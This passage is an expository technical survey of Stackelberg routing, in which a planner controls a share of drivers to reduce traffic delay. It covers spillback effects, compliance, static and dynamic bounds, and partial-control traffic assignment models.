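Yet almost all controlled drivers are better off with the scheme than without it. A driver who starts at minute 10 would arrive at minute 50 if nobody were controlled, but with α = 0.8 arrives at minute 12 by the long road. Only drivers who start in the first half minute lose. However, each driver would prefer that the others take the long road.

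Incomplete compliance quickly uses up the margin. If 60% of drivers use a navigation service and a quarter of them ignore its directions, the effective share is 0.45. The spillback factor is then 0.36, just below 1/e, and the completion time is 56 minutes instead of 41.

The planner could pay drivers to comply. At α = 0.8, each of the 48 units on the long road would need compensation worth 2 minutes, or 96 unit-minutes in total. A toll of 2 minutes on the short road leads to the same traffic and raises 24 unit-minutes. Paying drivers is therefore much more expensive, though perhaps easier to introduce.

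The planner could also have drivers take turns. *Wardropian Cycles make traffic assignment both optimal and fair* (2025) proposes a cyclical equilibrium for connected autonomous vehicles that follow their instructions. If the planner controlled all vehicles in the two-road example, each could take the long road on four days out of five, for an average trip of 1.6 minutes. This would share the burden equally, but drivers could still save 2 minutes by disobeying on their long-road days. If the planner controls only 80% of the drivers, they cannot take turns, because all of them have to use the long road every day.

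A fleet owner has less reason to disobey than a single driver does, because the fleet's own vehicles queue behind each other. Suppose a fleet makes up a share α of the traffic throughout. Its vehicles arrive at minute 50 on average if they all take the short road, and at about minute 51 − 50α if they all take the long road. A fleet with more than about 2% of the traffic therefore improves its own average arrival time by using the long road. With 10% of the traffic, its average arrival improves from minute 50 to minute 46, and everyone else gains slightly more.

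### Where the idea comes from

Researchers first studied this kind of control for static traffic, where flows are constant and the travel time on each road depends only on how much traffic uses it. Korilis, Lazar and Orda proposed the approach in 1997 and identified conditions under which a leader can bring about the best possible flow. Roughgarden then formulated the version that most later work uses, in which a leader routes a share α of the traffic to minimize total travel time and the remaining drivers respond selfishly.

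Two of Roughgarden's strategies start from the optimal flow for all the traffic. *Largest latency first* assigns the controlled drivers to the slowest routes in that flow, because selfish drivers would avoid them. *Scale* divides the controlled drivers among the routes in the same proportions as the optimal flow.

A standard example has two parallel roads. One always takes an hour, and the other takes x hours when a fraction x of the traffic uses it. Selfish drivers all choose the second road and take an hour each. An even split is optimal and reduces the average travel time to 45 minutes. If a planner routes a quarter of the drivers, the largest-latency-first strategy reduces the average to about 49 minutes and the scale strategy reduces it to about 53. If the planner routes half of them, largest latency first reaches the optimum, while scale gives about 49 minutes.

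In the two-road spillback example, the largest-latency-first strategy sends every controlled driver down the long road. The Scale strategy would send a fifth of them down the short road. At α = 0.5, Scale would give a spillback factor of 0.33 instead of 0.4, and the last driver would arrive at minute 61 instead of minute 51.

For parallel roads, Roughgarden proved that the largest-latency-first strategy keeps total travel time within a factor 1/α of the optimum, no matter how travel times depend on traffic. Without control, no such bound exists. Finding the best strategy is NP-hard even on parallel roads with linear travel times. Chaitanya Swamy later proved a bound of 1 + 1/α for series-parallel networks with one origin and one destination.

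*Stackelberg Routing in Arbitrary Networks* (Bonifaci, Harks and Schäfer, 2010) settled an open question by proving that no bound depending only on α holds for every network. The proof uses a network with a main road made up of k consecutive stretches. Through traffic uses all of them and crosses each in no time if it has the road to itself. Each stretch also has a group of local drivers, who can use either that stretch or their own road, which takes 1 unit of time. If the whole group uses the stretch, it also takes 1 unit of time.

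Selfish local drivers therefore crowd onto the main road, where they save little or no time but delay the through traffic on every stretch. The leader can't stop this, because the local groups make up a share (1 + α)/2 of all traffic, which is more than α. With α = 0.5, total travel time is at least about k/9 times the optimum, so the ratio grows without limit as the road gets longer. Bonifaci and his co-authors then connect all the groups to a common origin and destination, using roads whose travel times keep the groups close to their intended sizes, so the result also holds for traffic with a single destination.

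It holds for any share below 100% and for any behaviour of the drivers who are not selfish, so a population with half altruists can do just as badly.

Bonifaci and colleagues also prove several weaker guarantees:

- On a network with n junctions, m roads and a single destination, largest latency first keeps total travel time within a factor (n − 1)(m + 1/α) of the optimum. Only large networks can therefore produce very large losses.
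- A variant of scale does at least as well as the optimal flow for a larger amount of traffic, namely 1 + √(1 − α) times the actual amount. This factor is 2 without control, 1.71 at α = 0.5 and 1 with full control.
- If travel times grow linearly with traffic, scale reduces the worst-case ratio from 1.33 to 1.21 at α = 0.5. On one network, no strategy with this share can do better than 1.08.

### With spillback, three roads are enough

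The static bounds fail in the spillback model, even on the smallest networks. When the short road in the two-road example has capacity and storage ε, all selfish drivers still choose it and need at least 60(1 − α)/ε minutes to get through. With α = 0.9 and ε = 0.006, this is at least 1,000 minutes, compared with 22 minutes for the quickest flow. As ε shrinks, the loss grows without limit for any fixed share below 100%, whether the planner measures completion time or total delay.

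The network is series-parallel, so Swamy's static bound for the same share would be about 2.1. In the static model, when too many drivers use a road, the road itself slows down and some of them leave it. With spillback, the delay builds up on the approach instead and doesn't make anyone leave the short road.

Similarly, once the short road is full, the spillback factor is at most ε/(3(1 − α)), whatever routes the planner chooses. Controlling a fixed share of the drivers is therefore not enough to enforce c > 1/e on all networks. This answers Israel and Sering's question for a planner who can only direct a fixed share of the drivers, but not for one who also uses tolls or changes the roads.

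### What a given share guarantees at a fork

A guarantee has to take into account how unevenly the planned flow divides. The bound from the capacities, c_v ≥ p · c_w, where p is the blocking road's share of the planned flow, allows for the possibility that all arriving traffic wants the blocked exit. If the planner can ensure that at most a fraction s of it does, the bound improves to

c_v ≥ (p/s) · c_w.

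At a fork with two exits, suppose every incoming road carries the same mix of controlled and selfish drivers. If a fraction x of all arriving traffic consists of controlled drivers heading for the smaller exit, then s is at most 1 − α + x for that exit and 1 − x for the other. The planner can choose x to make the weaker of the two bounds as high as possible. If p is the smaller exit's share and neither exit is held up further ahead, the best guaranteed factor is the lower of p/(1 − α) and 1/(2 − α):

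| Fork | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.8 |
| 60/40 | 0.4 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.8 |
| 80/20 | 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 90/10 | 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

These values hold whatever routes the selfish drivers choose, so the planner doesn't need to compute an equilibrium. They come from a new calculation under the same assumptions as the bound derived from the capacities. At very uneven forks, the planner needs to control nearly all drivers, and closing the small exit sacrifices less.

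On larger networks, the controlled share of traffic can differ from one junction to the next. If the planner controls half the traffic and splits it evenly between two exits, but all selfish drivers pick the same exit, controlled drivers make up only a third of the traffic on that road. The guarantee at the next junction must then be based on a controlled share of one third instead of one half. *Resilience of Traffic Networks with Partially Controlled Routing* (2019) allows for such differences by giving each road its own fraction of drivers who follow the planner's directions.

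### Models with physical queues

Research on partial control has also moved beyond the static model to roads with "horizontal" queues, which take up road space, unlike "vertical" ones. In *On Stackelberg routing on parallel networks with horizontal queues*, Krichene, Reilly and colleagues (2012) asked how a coordinator who controls part of the flow should route it on parallel roads.

Such a road can carry the same flow with a few fast vehicles or with many slow ones in a jam. The static theory's assumption that travel time increases steadily with flow therefore no longer holds. The journal version, *Stackelberg Routing on Parallel Networks With Horizontal Queues* (2014), shows that several equilibria may exist as a result. Its strategy, "non-compliant first", starts with the best equilibrium for the selfish drivers and then fits the controlled drivers into the remaining capacity. This strategy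 is optimal in the paper's model and takes polynomial time to compute.

Jebbari, Krichene and colleagues (2013), in *Stackelberg thresholds on parallel networks with horizontal queues*, studied how large a share of traffic a planner must control to improve on the selfish outcome. In the two-road spillback example, the last driver arrives earlier if the planner controls more than 1% of drivers and sends them all down the long road.

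Parallel roads avoid the main difficulty of spillback because they share no approach where a queue for one road could delay drivers bound for another. *Discrete-Time System Optimal Dynamic Traffic Assignment (SO-DTA) with Partial Control* (Samaranayake et al., 2018) treats general networks, where this can happen. Its model divides each road into short cells and calculates, step by step, how much traffic each cell can send on and how much the next one can accept. The planner knows the origins and destinations of the controlled drivers and chooses their paths to minimize the total travel time of all drivers. For everyone else, the planner needs to know only what fraction turns which way at each junction.

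The program improves the routes gradually by calculating how a small change in each would affect total travel time. The researchers found a way to do this in which the amount of computation grows only in proportion to the size of the problem, so the program can handle many time steps. But the problem is not convex, so the program can stop at a solution that no small change improves, even though a better one exists.

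An early test on a network of ten cells and three routes shows how blocking causes this. With 32 vehicles and full control, the best total travel time was 178 units. When an incident temporarily closed a road on the first route and the vehicles kept to their old paths, the total rose to 244. The program found new routes with a total of 211, although 207 was possible. Vehicles bound for the closed road were also holding up vehicles behind them that were headed for the second route. Redirecting only some of them would not have cleared the way, so the program found no benefit in beginning to redirect them. It needed to control only 60% of the vehicles to reach 211.

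Another test used a model of an eight-mile stretch of Interstate 210 in California with a parallel main street. An incident closed two of the motorway's four lanes for 20 minutes. Diverting the excess traffic to the street eliminated the bottleneck, provided the street's full capacity was available to the diverted vehicles.

*On Convexity of Optimal Multi-Commodity Freeway Network Control* (2025) examines when motorway control problems with several kinds of traffic are convex. In a convex problem, a search that improves the routes step by step cannot get stuck at an inferior solution.

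These methods compute good routes for one network at a time, but they don't bound the price of anarchy or the spillback factor for general dynamic networks. The method of Samaranayake and colleagues also keeps the turning fractions of uncontrolled drivers fixed, so it doesn't account for how those drivers respond to the new traffic.

This omission makes no difference in the two-road example, where selfish drivers always take the short road. But suppose the short road has ample storage, so that selfish drivers divide 20 to 80 between the short and the long road, and the planner directs half of all drivers to the long road. The remaining selfish drivers move to the short road as soon as its queue begins to shrink, so both roads continue to take 2 minutes and the last driver still arrives at minute 22. A planner who assumed that these drivers still divide 20 to 80 would wrongly expect only 0.3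 units per minute to enter the short road and its queue of 1.2 units to disappear within 4 minutes.

*Assessing the impact of non-compliant users response to System-Optimal Dynamic Traffic Assignment* (2023) addresses this problem with a similar traffic model, in which the planner controls a varying part of the compliant traffic and has only limited knowledge of how the other drivers will respond.
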